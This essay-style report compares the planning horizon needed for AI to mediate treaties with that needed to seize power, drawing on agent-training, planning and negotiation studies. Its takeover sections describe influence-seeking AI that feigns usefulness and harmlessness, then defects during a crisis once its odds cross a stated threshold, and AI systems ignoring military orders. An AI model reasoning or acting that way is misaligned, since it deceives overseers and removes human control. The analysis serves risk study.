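Transfer from computing to dealing with people matters more for the lead, and *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) reports some transfer of this kind. Training on long command-line tasks raised success by 5.5 percentage points in simulated airline customer service and by 2.6 points in retail. It also raised the score on a test that mixes several kinds of service task from 20.5% to 31.8%. Serving an airline customer who wants a refund differs greatly from negotiating with a government that wants a dam, but in both cases the other party can refuse what the AI offers.

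Two experiments with smaller models give much less support to the idea of a general skill. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters in one simulated environment at a time, then tested them in four others. Success rose by as much as 79 points in the training environment, but by only 3.3 to 3.4 points on average in the others. Transfer was largest between similar tasks. For example, practice at answering questions with a search engine raised the larger model's score at online shopping from 29% to 47%, because both tasks require good searches. Practice in a simple grid world lowered the shopping score to 10%. The grid world lists the available actions at every step, and Xi and colleagues think the model came to depend on that list.

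In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) started with an 8-billion-parameter model that had some ability in four environments: online shopping, household chores, a science laboratory and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. They trained a separate copy in each environment and tested it in the other three. Success fell in all twelve comparisons, but it fell least after training in the laboratory and on Sokoban, which had the longest attempts and fairly detailed descriptions of each situation. Training on Sokoban even reduced success in the laboratory less than training on household chores did, although the chores look much more like laboratory work. This hints that hard planning problems teach something general, but Liu and colleagues caution that four environments are too few to be sure.

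The results may conflict because the models differed in size or in the variety of their training. Mehta and colleagues' model had 122 billion parameters and was trained on 27 kinds of task, whereas the smaller models in these comparisons were trained on only one. Xi and colleagues varied size and variety separately, but over a much smaller range. Average transfer was almost the same with 7 billion parameters as with 3 billion, and training the larger model in a second environment had mixed effects on its scores in the other three. Frontier developers use large models and varied tasks, so the favourable results are probably the better guide to what they will build.

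Even so, an AI's planning horizon may differ between fields. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) lengthened more than 700 tasks in four fields and found that the same agent could break down at very different points. Agents failed at web tasks after slight lengthening but held up for longer on database and operating-system tasks. The comparison is rough, because the same amount of lengthening may add more difficulty to a web task than to a database task. Still, the results make it risky to infer an AI's horizon in politics from its horizon in software.

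### Does skill at short tasks extend to long ones?

If planning were fully general, an AI that had mastered short chains of steps could combine them into longer ones. Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning* with a model they trained from scratch, so that they knew everything in its training data. The model had to make a target item by combining ingredients, using recipes it had learned in training. They counted a task as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded.

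After training only on tasks of one to five steps, the model solved 93% of new tasks of that length, 0.8% of tasks with six to eight steps, and none with nine or more. Adding 5% of the available six-to-eight-step examples raised success at that length to 52%. After training on all the shorter examples, the model solved 2.7% of the longest tasks. Adding 5% of the available long examples raised this to 11%, and adding half of them raised it to 79%.

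Models may sometimes fail at long tasks for reasons other than poor planning. In *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer*, Nie, Lan and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to process tables of data in four steps. It completed all 20 test tasks of that length, but only 5 of 20 with eight steps and none with sixteen. When they hid the contents of every table except those needed for the next step, the same model completed all 20 eight-step tasks and 18 of the 20 sixteen-step tasks. Hiding the other tables also hinted at what to do next, so this isn't a fair test of what the model can do alone. But the model could evidently carry out far more steps than its first results suggested, and much of its difficulty was in picking out the relevant information as the amount of information grew.

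Larger models seem to do better on tasks longer than those they were trained on. *CrossEnv* (2026) trained models on tasks that needed at most 14 tool calls, then tested them on tasks that needed 16 to 18 or 24 to 28. Models with 4 billion and 8 billion parameters improved on both sets as training went on, while a model with 1.7 billion got worse on the longer tasks late in training.

So skill learned on short tasks can extend to tasks about twice as long, and a little practice on long tasks can help a great deal. But all of these tasks give feedback quickly, and they provide very little evidence about whether skill extends from tasks that take hours to plans that take years. Neither a mediator nor a usurper would have much practice with plans that long.

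### Shared skill with different thresholds

Even if both tasks use exactly the same skill, they may need different amounts of it, so the gap between AI that can settle disputes and AI that can seize power could be short or fairly long. The invented cases above had 90 dependent steps for the treaty and 200 for the takeover. If the number of steps an AI can handle doubled every six months, and nothing else mattered, an AI could mediate the treaty about seven months before one could carry out the takeover. If the takeover needed 2,000 steps, the gap would be about 27 months.

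The two tasks also require different knowledge. Men and colleagues distinguish general planning patterns, such as working out what a goal requires before acting, from planning knowledge, such as the recipe for a particular item. Their model learned patterns from a more capable teacher model much more easily than it learned knowledge. When the teacher used the same recipes as the model, the model's average success rate was 47%. When the teacher was just as good but used different recipes, the rate was 37%, lower than the 44% the model achieved before the teaching. If real planning works the same way, an AI could carry good planning habits over from mediation to takeover, but it wouldn't learn how to gain power from knowing treaty law.

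Some of a mediator's knowledge would carry over, though, because both tasks depend on understanding people. *SPIRAL* (2025) trained specialist models by having each play a simple game against itself. Each specialist also did well at an unfamiliar game that called for similar skills, and the one trained on negotiation did well at Truth and Deception. *MARSHAL* (2025) found that practice at noughts and crosses, a purely competitive game, also improved a model's play in a small version of Hanabi, a cooperative card game. These games are short and have fixed rules, so they can't show how much a skilled mediator would know about seizing power, but the results suggest that training an AI to bargain could also make it better at deceiving.

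## The view that takeover needs no long plan

Takeover stories contain long plans partly because a writer who knows the ending can work back from it and make each step lead to the next. A historian can do the same for a company that grew from a garage into a monopoly, even if its founders never looked more than a few months ahead. So the number of steps in an account of how an AI gained power doesn't show how many the AI foresaw.

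A takeover could happen without a long plan in three ways. A much stronger AI might win with short, simple plans in whatever field gives it the largest advantage. A weaker AI might gather influence as chances arose, and aim at takeover only once success was likely. Or power might pass to AI systems without any of them planning it. These routes have different weak points and different consequences for whether AI mediators arrive first.

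### Short plans from a much stronger AI

Barak and Edelman doubt that AI would be much better at long-term strategy than people assisted by capable short-term AI. One reader of their essay, trying to guess how the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky would answer, granted this point but argued that a superintelligent AI with no advantage in long-term planning would instead make short, simple plans in fields where it had one, such as engineering. Similarly, a chess grandmaster doesn't need deep strategy to beat a beginner, because the beginner will soon leave a piece undefended for the grandmaster to take.

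This reply avoids the argument from chaos, because small errors have little time to grow in a plan that takes only days or weeks. But the AI would still have to be far stronger than people and all their short-term AI tools combined. That could happen if one system were well ahead of every other, or if people's tools didn't do what they wanted, which another reader pointed out often happens.

Carlsmith thinks the classic arguments about AI risk depend heavily on a gap of this size. They assume that some AIs will be able to take over very easily, with a very high chance of success, and in many ways. If the gap is smaller, the consequences of failure matter much more, and the AI may have only a few routes to power. Developers might block those with fairly crude inhibitions, such as a trained aversion to deceiving people. An AI with many routes could probably find one that its inhibitions didn't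 cover.

The time between AI that can mediate and AI that can seize power would then depend on how suddenly one system pulled ahead of the others. In *What failure looks like* (2019), Christiano thinks failure probably won't match the "stereotyped image" of a powerful, malicious AI attacking by surprise, but he expects something closer to that image if progress is fast enough. If several developers stay close together, AI good enough to mediate should arrive well before any system can overwhelm all the others, but a system that leaps ahead could gain both abilities at almost the same time.

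### How short plans add up

An AI without an overwhelming advantage would have to make many more moves, but it might not have to plan them all in advance. Robotics engineers often use receding-horizon planning, in which a planner looks a short way ahead, takes one step and then plans again:

1. Observe the current situation.
2. List the possible sequences of the next few moves.
3. Score each sequence by adding what it gains along the way to an evaluation function's estimate of the situation at the end.
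4. Make only the first move of the best sequence.
5. Observe what happened and start again.

Suppose a farmer has two fields and six seasons. Each season, the farmer can either clear one more field or harvest one sack of grain from every field. Of the 64 possible sequences, the best is to clear twice and then harvest four times, which yields 16 sacks. The table compares this plan with those of three farmers who look only two seasons ahead.

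| How the farmer plans | What the farmer does | Sacks |
|---|---|---|
| Examines all 64 sequences | Clears twice, harvests four times | 16 |
| Two seasons ahead, valuing each field at one sack per season left | Clears twice, harvests four times | 16 |
| Two seasons ahead, with no evaluation | Harvests six times | 12 |
| Two seasons ahead, valuing each field at ten sacks whatever the season | Clears six times | 0 |

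The farmer with the good evaluation first compares four sequences. Clearing twice would leave four fields and four seasons, worth 16 sacks. Clearing then harvesting gives 3 + 12 = 15, harvesting then clearing gives 2 + 12 = 14, and harvesting twice gives 4 + 8 = 12. So the farmer clears a field, and by the same method clears another next season and harvests from then on. The farmer with the poor evaluation also begins by clearing but never allows for the end of the sixth season, so a bad evaluation can be worse than none.

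*A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives the general rule that a better evaluation function allows a shorter lookahead. A planner with a perfect evaluation could take the move that scores best without looking any further ahead, while a planner that works everything out to the end needs no evaluation. *Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter* (2018) recommends a short lookahead between these extremes, so that a robot doesn't rely entirely on either its planner or its evaluation. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, replanning after each move often works even with an inaccurate model, because each new plan uses what the planner has just observed.

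Short lookahead fails when the way forward begins with a step that looks bad. In *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (2021), a controller that planned five steps ahead stopped in front of large obstacles because the benefit of going round them lay beyond those five steps. Adding a learned evaluation helped only somewhat. Takeover may involve similar obstacles. For example, an AI might have to give up some influence now to be in a better position later, and with short lookahead it would not do so if its evaluation counted only present influence.

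A good evaluation is also hard to get. *The Value of Planning for Infinite-Horizon Model Predictive Control* (2021) says that learning one that is accurate in every situation is typically infeasible, even in robotics. Politics is surely harder. An AI could still make rough estimates, since money, allies and freedom of action help with almost any later plan. It could use those estimates to build up its position, but they would help much less in deciding when to stop building and act, which is the decision the farmer with the poor evaluation got wrong.

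### The effective horizon

Some long tasks need very little lookahead, and others need a great deal. To measure the difference, Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, started from a very simple planner. At each step, it tries every possible sequence of the next *k* actions. After each sequence it acts at random until the task ends, repeats this *m* times, and averages the scores. It then fixes the first action of the best sequence and moves on to the next step. If each step offers *A* actions, the effective horizon is

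*H* = min<sub>*k*</sub> (*k* + log<sub>*A*</sub> *m<sub>k</sub>*)

where *m<sub>k</sub>* is the smallest number of random continuations that gives the planner at least an even chance of finding the best course of action. For a task with *T* steps, the planner needs *T*<sup>2</sup>*A<sup>H</sup>* steps of practice. In the worst case, a learner needs about *TA<sup>T</sup>*/2.

The invented takeover described earlier had 200 steps with twenty options at each. If looking two moves ahead and trying 400 random continuations were enough, its effective horizon would be 2 + log<sub>20</sub> 400 = 4. The planner would then need about 6.4 billion steps of practice, compared with roughly 10<sup>262</sup> in the worst case.

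Laidlaw and colleagues use three toy tasks to show that the effective horizon is short when good early actions raise the average reward even if later actions are random. If only one exact sequence of actions earns a reward, the effective horizon is about as long as the task. If every correct action earns a reward, it is very short and barely depends on the task's length. It stays short even if all those rewards arrive at the end, because a good start still raises the average.

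This is common in games. Laidlaw and colleagues examined 155 game environments lasting 10 to 200 steps. In about two-thirds of them, a player could play perfectly by always choosing the action with the best average score if every later move were random. For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, the effective horizon was at most 10.2. In *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments*, Laidlaw, Zhu and colleagues (2023) made the games less predictable by adding a 25% chance at each step that the game would repeat the player's previous action. The same rule still came close to the best possible score in more than half of the games.

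The effective horizon for takeover could be short if an AI's early steps gain it resources that help whatever it does next. But if one missing piece would ruin the plan, takeover resembles the toy task with a single winning sequence. The planner in these studies also gets to practise an enormous number of times in an environment that doesn't change its defences after a loss, and an AI that tried to take over would have neither advantage. A short effective horizon also doesn't favour takeover over bargaining, because a mediator can often tell that a concession has brought the parties closer without knowing what the final treaty will contain.

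### Gathering influence and acting late

*What failure looks like* describes AI systems that might gain power through a series of short plans. Some systems might come out of training seeking influence because doing well in training would serve their own goal, as in deceptive alignment. Christiano doesn't know how common they would be, but thinks it very plausible that they would arise by default. Early on, they would mostly make themselves useful and look harmless, which doesn't require a plan for the final seizure of power. For example, they might give sensible policy advice so that more people consulted them.

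Influence-seeking systems would stop cooperating once society depended so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover from many failures at once. They would then have more to gain from controlling what came after a catastrophe. Christiano expects the catastrophe to come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when a few failures could set off many others.

Carlsmith's account of an AI's incentives shows why an opportunist could manage with so little planning. Suppose an AI assigns a value *S* to a successful takeover, *F* to a failed one and *B* to its best peaceful alternative. It does better by trying if its chance of success is above

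(*B* − *F*) / (*S* − *F*)

If *S* is 100, *F* is 0 and *B* is 80, the AI's chance of success must be above 80%. The AI can cooperate for years while its chance is only 10%, then act if a crisis it didn't cause raises the chance to 90%. It needs to estimate its present chances well, which includes predicting what other AIs will do. That may be difficult, but it is a different skill from planning years ahead.

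An opportunistic AI still has to get through a decisive stage. Carl Shulman, a researcher, commented on Christiano's essay because he worried that readers would imagine these scenarios without robot armies. He thought AI systems would end up with military power that even a united humanity couldn't overcome. Carlsmith likewise expects an AI to aim directly at takeover at some point, though at first it may want only a little more freedom, more resources or better odds of survival. Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which military leaders give an order, find that nobody carries it out, and then find that their orders to deal with the disobedience are ignored too. Even that requires enough systems to disobey at about the same time. The decisive stage might take only a few moves, but the AI might not get a second chance if it fails.

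AI mediators would almost certainly come before a takeover in this scenario, because influence-seeking systems gain their position by doing useful work such as mediation. But this lead would help less than it seemed to, because a mediator that both governments trusted might itself be seeking influence, and every successful treaty would give it more. A long period without trouble wouldn't be very reassuring either. Christiano points out that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one that would prompt a stronger response.

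### Losing power without an attacker

The other half of *What failure looks like* describes a failure that could happen even if no AI system sought influence. Trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. For example, a drop in reported crime is easier to measure than crime prevention, but discouraging complaints can also lower reported crime. People can correct such problems for a while, but as AI makes society more complex, they can no longer work out the corrections themselves and hand that job to AI as well. Christiano thinks there may be no moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong.

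Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues give a fuller account in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well largely because they need people. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. States need taxpayers, as well as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, those dependencies weaken. Companies and governments that keep humans in charge fall behind those that don't.

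Kulveit and colleagues expect that attempts to fix one system will put more strain on another. If people lose their wages, for instance, a government could tax AI companies and use the money to support everyone. Citizens would then depend on a state that no longer needed their taxes. In the milder outcome, people stay rich but have less and less say over what happens. In the worse one, they struggle to afford land, energy and food even as the economy grows fast.

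Nobody has to plan any of this. Society behaves rather like the farmer with the poor evaluation. Each company or government chooses its next step by profit, growth or security. These used to be tolerable guides to human welfare because people did most of the work. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) describes how the same thing could happen within a team. A team of people and AI might produce work that reflects the people's values less well than work they did alone, yet still win business because it is faster or more capable.

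It is debatable whether a gradual loss of control would be a takeover. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classes it as unintentional and attributes it to many agents, with no single defining event. But a process is a takeover if it leaves humans unable to take back their power. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets a similar test for the permanent disempowerment of survivors: they must have lost both meaningful influence and any realistic means of restoring it. A gradual process could pass both tests, but it would fail both if a small group of people kept control of the AI.

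*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a critique posted on the AI Alignment Forum, calls that last outcome much more likely. If wages disappear, income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. They can have AI invest for them and tell them truthfully where events are heading. The critique argues that it is therefore hard to see how the leaders of the main countries and AI companies would lose power unless their AI were misaligned, meaning that it didn't do what they wanted. Its guess is that if technical alignment were solved, all humans losing power would be about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

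Kulveit replied that formal power doesn't always remain real power. English kings once had a large say in customs duties and could spend the money. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but he has little control over it. Another commenter objected that English kings hadn't lost power quietly. Charles I was executed, and Parliament later replaced James II with a king who accepted tighter limits. The commenter reads that history better, and it counts against the idea that people would lose power without a fight.

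In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) makes this objection in general terms, arguing that gradual scenarios include the feedback that makes matters worse but omit the feedback that would slow or reverse the damage. People who lose jobs or freedom organise. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, as did farm labourers in the 1830s, and American screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Countries also have different institutions, so the same technology is unlikely to have the same effect everywhere. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which the mere expectation of an AI breakthrough provokes a reaction strong enough to redirect AI's development.

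The examples show that resistance is likely, but not that it would succeed. Jedlička acknowledges that the direct effect of machine-breaking was often short-lived. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated police and armies could make protest and revolution ineffective, a point Jedlička thinks they treat only in passing. The outcome probably depends on timing, because strikes work only while employers need workers, and soldiers can refuse orders only while armies need soldiers. Jedlička also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenario for a long time before unrest broke out. By then, people might have lost much of that leverage. If AI systems then defeated the unrest, the gradual process would have included a decisive stage.

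Gradual disempowerment needs no particular planning horizon, but it does need AI that can replace people in almost every role. Mediation is one of those roles, so AI mediators would probably arrive before the process was complete, though perhaps not before it began. The critique on the AI Alignment Forum argues that a slow process would leave time for a response, and that a handful of governments and companies could coordinate, with AI to help them. One of Kulveit's co-authors answered that cooperation usually creates a bargaining problem, because there is no clearly correct way to divide the gains. AI mediators could be unusually useful here, because they could propose a division. But if governments relied on AI for every such bargain, they would give up another of the decisions they were trying to keep.

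## How far ahead negotiators look

All three views share the assumption that bargaining needs little lookahead. The invented water treaty needed only three moves, but only because the example was set up that way. Experiments with people and machines can test the assumption, although most end when the parties reach a deal and only a few track what happens afterward.

### A game with three rounds

Economists use a bargaining game to study how far ahead negotiators look. In the game, delay shrinks the amount to be divided. Suppose Ann and Ben have $5.00 to divide. Ann proposes a split, and if Ben accepts, the game ends. If he refuses, the pot shrinks to $2.50 and Ben makes a proposal. If Ann refuses that, the pot shrinks to $1.25 and Ann makes a last proposal. If Ben refuses again, neither gets anything.

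Backward induction solves the game by reasoning from the last round back to the first. It assumes that both players care only about money, and that each knows this about the other.

| Round | Pot | Proposer | What the other player gets by refusing | Best proposal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1.25 | Ann | Nothing | Ann keeps $1.25 |
| 2 | $2.50 | Ben | $1.25 | Ben offers $1.25 and keeps $1.25 |
| 1 | $5.00 | Ann | $1.25 | Ann offers $1.25 and keeps $3.75 |

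In the last round, Ben does no better by refusing, so Ann can keep almost everything. Ben therefore has to offer her $1.25 in the second round, which leaves him $1.25. Ann can work this out before making her first offer, so she opens by offering Ben $1.25, and he accepts. *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses* (1993) used this version of the game.

A player who looks less far ahead makes a different offer. If Ann considered the second round but forgot the third, she would expect Ben to claim the whole $2.50 in the second round, so she would offer him $2.50 now. Because that is also an even split, an observer who saw only the offer couldn't tell whether Ann was being fair or short-sighted.

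Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (2002), in *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction*, avoided this problem by recording what players looked at before they made an offer. The computer hid the size of each pot, and players could uncover the pots one at a time, as often as they liked. They couldn't write the amounts down, and the amounts changed between games, so they had to keep looking (Crawford, *Measuring cognition in economic decisions*, 2015). Someone using backward induction would look at the last pot first, then compare it with the second, and then the second with the first.

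Many players did not do this. About 10% never looked at the last pot. Some treated the first round as if it were the whole game, while others looked one or two rounds ahead. The fewer rounds ahead players looked, the further their offers were from $1.25.

Johnson and colleagues also had people play against a computer, and told them it would play perfectly. They taught some of these players backward induction before the game.

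| Who made the offer | Who received it | Average offer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained player | Another person | $2.11 |
| Untrained player | Computer | $1.84 |
| Trained player | Computer | $1.22 |

People playing against a computer have no reason to be fair to it or to fear that it will reject money out of spite. The drop from $2.11 to $1.84 therefore roughly measures the effect of these motives, and the further drop to $1.22 roughly measures the effect of limited reasoning. By this estimate, limited reasoning explains about 70% of the total difference. The working-paper version of *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* also attributes most of the departure from perfect play to limited computation and some to fairness. Crawford reads the evidence as closer to half and half.

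So people bargain without looking even two rounds ahead, though they can quickly learn to. Whether the skill helps them depends on who they bargain with. When trained players met untrained ones, offers ended up about halfway between $1.25 and $2.11. The trained players had presumably found that offering $1.25 was risky, because people in such games often refuse a low offer even though refusing costs them money. A mediator in the same position would gain more from predicting how people react than how perfect reasoners would.

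Changing the number of rounds also tests whether players look ahead. If the game above stopped after the second round, Ann's best offer would be $2.50 instead of $1.25, so players who reasoned from the end would respond strongly to the change. *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?* (Fu, Hanaki and Wang, 2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Heggedal and McKay that found no sign that players responded to the number of rounds. It also describes a 1990 experiment in which players usually agreed immediately, on terms that fitted rules of thumb about equality better than backward induction.

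### What skilled negotiators plan for

Most players in laboratory studies are beginners dividing small sums. Professionals might look much further ahead, but they rarely let researchers watch. Rackham and Carlisle's *The Effective Negotiator* (1978) reported one of the few studies of real negotiations. Huthwaite, the consultancy where Rackham and Carlisle worked, gives the figures in a reprint, *The Behaviour of Successful Negotiators*.

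The researchers chose 49 negotiators whom both sides rated as effective, who had a record of significant success, and whose agreements had rarely failed when the parties tried to carry them out. Twenty-nine worked in labour relations, for unions or for management. The researchers observed the 49 in 103 sessions and compared them with a group of "average" negotiators.

Before many of the sessions, the researchers encouraged the negotiators to talk about their plans and recorded what they said. They counted a comment as long-term if it concerned anything beyond the immediate implementation of the issue under discussion. About 4% of the average negotiators' comments were long-term. The share was higher among skilled negotiators, whose agreements usually worked, but still only 8.5%.

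When planning, the skilled negotiators considered more possible outcomes than average negotiators did, including ones the other side might propose, and gave more than three times as much attention to common ground. They tended to set a range they would accept, while average negotiators tended to fix on a single figure.

Skilled negotiators also planned for each issue separately, as if the others didn't exist. Average negotiators often planned to cover the issues in a set order, and got into difficulty if the other side wanted to start with the last one. Planning for each issue separately keeps the chain of dependent steps short, so a surprise on one issue does less damage to the plans for the rest.

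Once talks began, skilled negotiators were more likely than average ones to summarise what both sides had said and check that they understood it the same way. Average negotiators often left an ambiguity alone on purpose because they feared that clearing it up would lose them the agreement. A negotiator who clears up an ambiguity doesn't have to foresee the particular quarrel it would cause three years later, so good habits can partly replace looking ahead.

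The figures are only a rough guide to how far ahead these people looked. One comment about the distant future may matter more than fifty about next week, and an experienced negotiator may sense that a clause will cause trouble without saying why. Huthwaite acknowledges that the method may have encouraged people to talk about short-term issues, and that some comments were hard to classify. The average group also included people whose record the researchers didn't know. The parties turned the researchers away on more than twenty occasions, possibly from the most delicate negotiations. The skilled negotiators made twice as many long-term comments as the others, as one would expect if foresight helps agreements to last.

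Later work is consistent with the idea that negotiators plan in short stretches. *The Practice of Preparation for Complex Negotiations* follows one company's negotiating team over a long period. The team kept preparing throughout the talks, meeting after each round to discuss what had happened and again just before the next. This is much like the receding-horizon planning used in robot controllers.

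Keniston, Larsen and colleagues (2021), in *Fairness in Incomplete Information Bargaining*, studied records of offers from seven real settings, including used cars, insurance claims, rickshaw rides and international trade tariffs. In all seven, negotiators favoured offers halfway between the two most recent ones. If a seller wants $10,000 for a car and a buyer has offered $8,000, the next offer is especially likely to be $9,000. Anyone can follow that rule without looking ahead. However, Keniston and colleagues prove that fully rational players with private information could produce the same pattern, so the pattern doesn't establish that negotiators are short-sighted.

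### Diplomacy and the Habermas Machine

The first programs to do well at something like international negotiation also looked only a short way ahead. They played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players control the European powers of the early twentieth century. Players write orders for their armies and fleets in secret, and all the orders take effect at the same time. In the full game, players talk privately before each turn, and no rule makes them keep their promises.

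In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) built a program for the version of Diplomacy without talking. They first trained a neural network on human games to predict which orders a person would give. On each turn, the program simulated the turn many times, using the most likely orders for each power. After each simulation, it made every power more likely to choose the orders that would have served it better. This process, called regret minimisation, moves towards a set of orders where no power could do better by changing only its own.

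The program searched over the current turn only. To judge a set of orders, it briefly simulated the rest of the game, with every power playing as the network predicted, and then scored the resulting position with an evaluation function. It started a new search on the next turn. Searching one turn at a time was enough to put it in the top 2% of players on a popular Diplomacy website, although a game can last for dozens of turns.

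Meta's CICERO (2022) added conversation. It predicted each player's moves from the board and their messages, chose its own orders based on those predictions, and wrote messages to win support for its plan. Separate filters removed messages that made no sense or would have harmed its position. In 40 online games against people, CICERO scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game.

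CICERO's developers pointed out that it evaluated messages only by their effect on the current turn's orders. It didn't model how a broken promise might affect its relationship with another player ten turns later. So even without planning its relationships, a program could persuade people to cooperate, and do it better than most of them. The same omission would be much more serious in a mediator, who has to keep both sides' trust for years.

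*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes the Habermas Machine, which was closer to mediation. Members of a small group each wrote their opinion on a political question. One AI model drafted many possible group statements, a second predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule picked the winner. The members then criticised the winning statement, and the system used their criticisms to draft and rank revised statements. People preferred the results to statements by human mediators 56% of the time.

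This loop requires looking one move ahead, from a draft to people's reactions. It doesn't require predicting their criticisms, because they can be asked for them. But the members only had to endorse a statement. It didn't require any of them to give up water or money, and it contained no commitments that anyone could break.

Since then, researchers have mostly tested general-purpose language models instead of building a new program for each game. In 2026, Duffy and colleagues published software that lets any large language model play the full version of Diplomacy. Commercial use has grown too. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) mentions that Walmart uses AI agents to negotiate small contracts with thousands of suppliers, and that a recent competition involved more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents.

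### Language models find deals by haggling

Liang and Xu's own experiment compares AI negotiators with a theoretical ideal. A seller makes a product for $30 a unit, and a buyer can resell it for $60. They must agree on a quantity and a total payment within ten rounds, or both get nothing. The buyer knows whether demand will be high (about 80 units) or low (about 40). The seller knows only that the two are equally likely.

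The seller has to think ahead because it doesn't know whether the buyer expects high or low demand. A buyer who expects high demand has reason to pretend otherwise, in the hope of better terms. When the seller goes first, its best opening offer is one that a high-demand buyer will accept and a low-demand buyer will refuse. The low-demand buyer then makes a counteroffer, which the seller accepts. When the buyer goes first, ideal players settle in the first round. Across all conditions, ideal players take an average of 1.25 rounds and never more than two.

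Liang and Xu ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The prompts explained the rules and payoffs but gave no advice on strategy. The table covers the main set of 2,160 negotiations, in which each model played against a copy of itself. The last column counts contracts that lost money for one party.

| Players | Reached agreement | Average rounds | Share of possible joint profit | Loss-making contracts |
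|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theoretical ideal | 100% | 1.25 | 100% | None |
| Strongest models | 100% | 3.25 | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Middle tier | 99.9% | 2.93 | 96.4% | 0.6% |
| Weakest tier | 96.8% | 2.75 | 91.0% | 19.2% |

The strongest models, GPT-5.2, Gemini-3-Pro and Qwen3-Max, took the most rounds to reach a deal. Liang and Xu think these models were searching for a good contract by making proposals and learning from the refusals, while weaker models settled for an early guess. If more capable models simply looked further ahead, they should have finished sooner. An AI can evidently reach nearly the best possible deal without working it out in advance, if the other side will keep talking.

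Liang and Xu made delay harmful by telling the agents that each extra round reduced the value of a deal, by 10% for a patient party and by as much as 60% for an impatient one. With these reductions included, the models achieved only 66.2% of the possible profit, compared with 96.4% for ideal players. The penalty is artificial, since a round between AI agents takes seconds, and Liang and Xu describe it as a stress test. But governments in the middle of a war or an arms race may suffer heavy losses with each failed round. In such cases, a mediator that could identify the right terms immediately would be much more valuable than one that had to find them by trial and error.

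Other tests also show that reaching agreement has become easy for models. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, tested models from the time of GPT-4o and earlier, which closed between 70% and 89% of deals on average. Some of the behaviour was plainly confused, as when one buyer offered $480, lowered its offer to $475 and then $450, and later returned to $480. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, found that frontier models now close nearly every deal that is possible. The tests differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the improvement is clear.

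Zhang and colleagues had 13 AI agents bargain over a price with a simulated counterpart, 1,800 times each. Because they had programmed the counterpart, they knew its limits, urgency and attitude, and could check whether an agent had worked these out. Even the best models differed in how much value they won, how well they used hints in the counterpart's messages and how accurately they judged its position. These are failures to understand the current situation, and planning further ahead wouldn't fix them.

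An AI negotiator can be too ready to agree. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) reports that frontier models accept deals that leave them worse off, and fail to walk away when no price would suit both sides. The strongest models in Liang and Xu's experiment avoided loss-making contracts, but a profitable contract was always available, so they never had to recognise that no deal was possible. A mediator sometimes has to recognise this, because a government may prefer its current position to anything the other side could accept.

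In a tournament of 15,000 negotiations between five frontier models, Bergemann and colleagues found that the most successful models opened with ambitious offers, conceded gradually and were patient. They won the largest share of the gains and made the most deals. Models that conceded quickly did badly on both measures when they were buying. Patience over a few rounds takes only modest foresight, because the negotiator just has to see that a better offer may come if it waits.

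Training can push a model toward better terms or toward more deals. Bergemann and colleagues first trained two small models on examples of negotiation, which roughly doubled their share of the gains but made them close fewer deals. Reinforcement learning then brought the number of deals back up but reduced their share somewhat. The reward didn't distinguish between sensibly walking away and foolishly accepting, so the models learned to close deals. Rewarding an AI mediator for signed agreements could have much the same result.

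### When the parties have to carry out the deal

All of these tests end once the parties reach an agreement. *TradeWar* (Kong, Yang and Hou, 2026) instead simulates five years in which six countries negotiate once a year over tariffs and how much of each product they buy from one another. The program turns their agreements into policy, calculates every three months how much they actually trade, and updates each country's economy. It then scores each country on growth, inflation, unemployment, trade balance and whether it obtained the supplies it needed.

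Deals can fail here in ways that don't show up in price bargaining. Two countries may agree on better market access without naming any term that the program can put into effect. Or they may sign a valid contract for more cobalt than the exporter can produce, so its customers have to share what there is. Deals also affect countries outside them. If an importer buys a product equally from two suppliers and then promises 30% of its purchases to a third, the first two drop from 50% each to 35%. They then have a reason to look for other partners or to demand more the next time they negotiate.

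Kong and colleagues compared five kinds of agent. One acted at random and one followed fixed rules. The other three used the language model GPT-4o-mini. The simplest of these was only told to reason step by step, and the second could also remember earlier events in the same game. The third, called TACTIC, kept profiles of its counterparts, made short plans and reviewed how its past deals worked out.

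| Agent | Proposals that ended in agreement | Trade targets met | Economic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 15% | 9.2% | 38.4 |
| Fixed rules | 35% | 28.4% | 46.9 |
| Language model | 75% | 43.6% | 57.1 |
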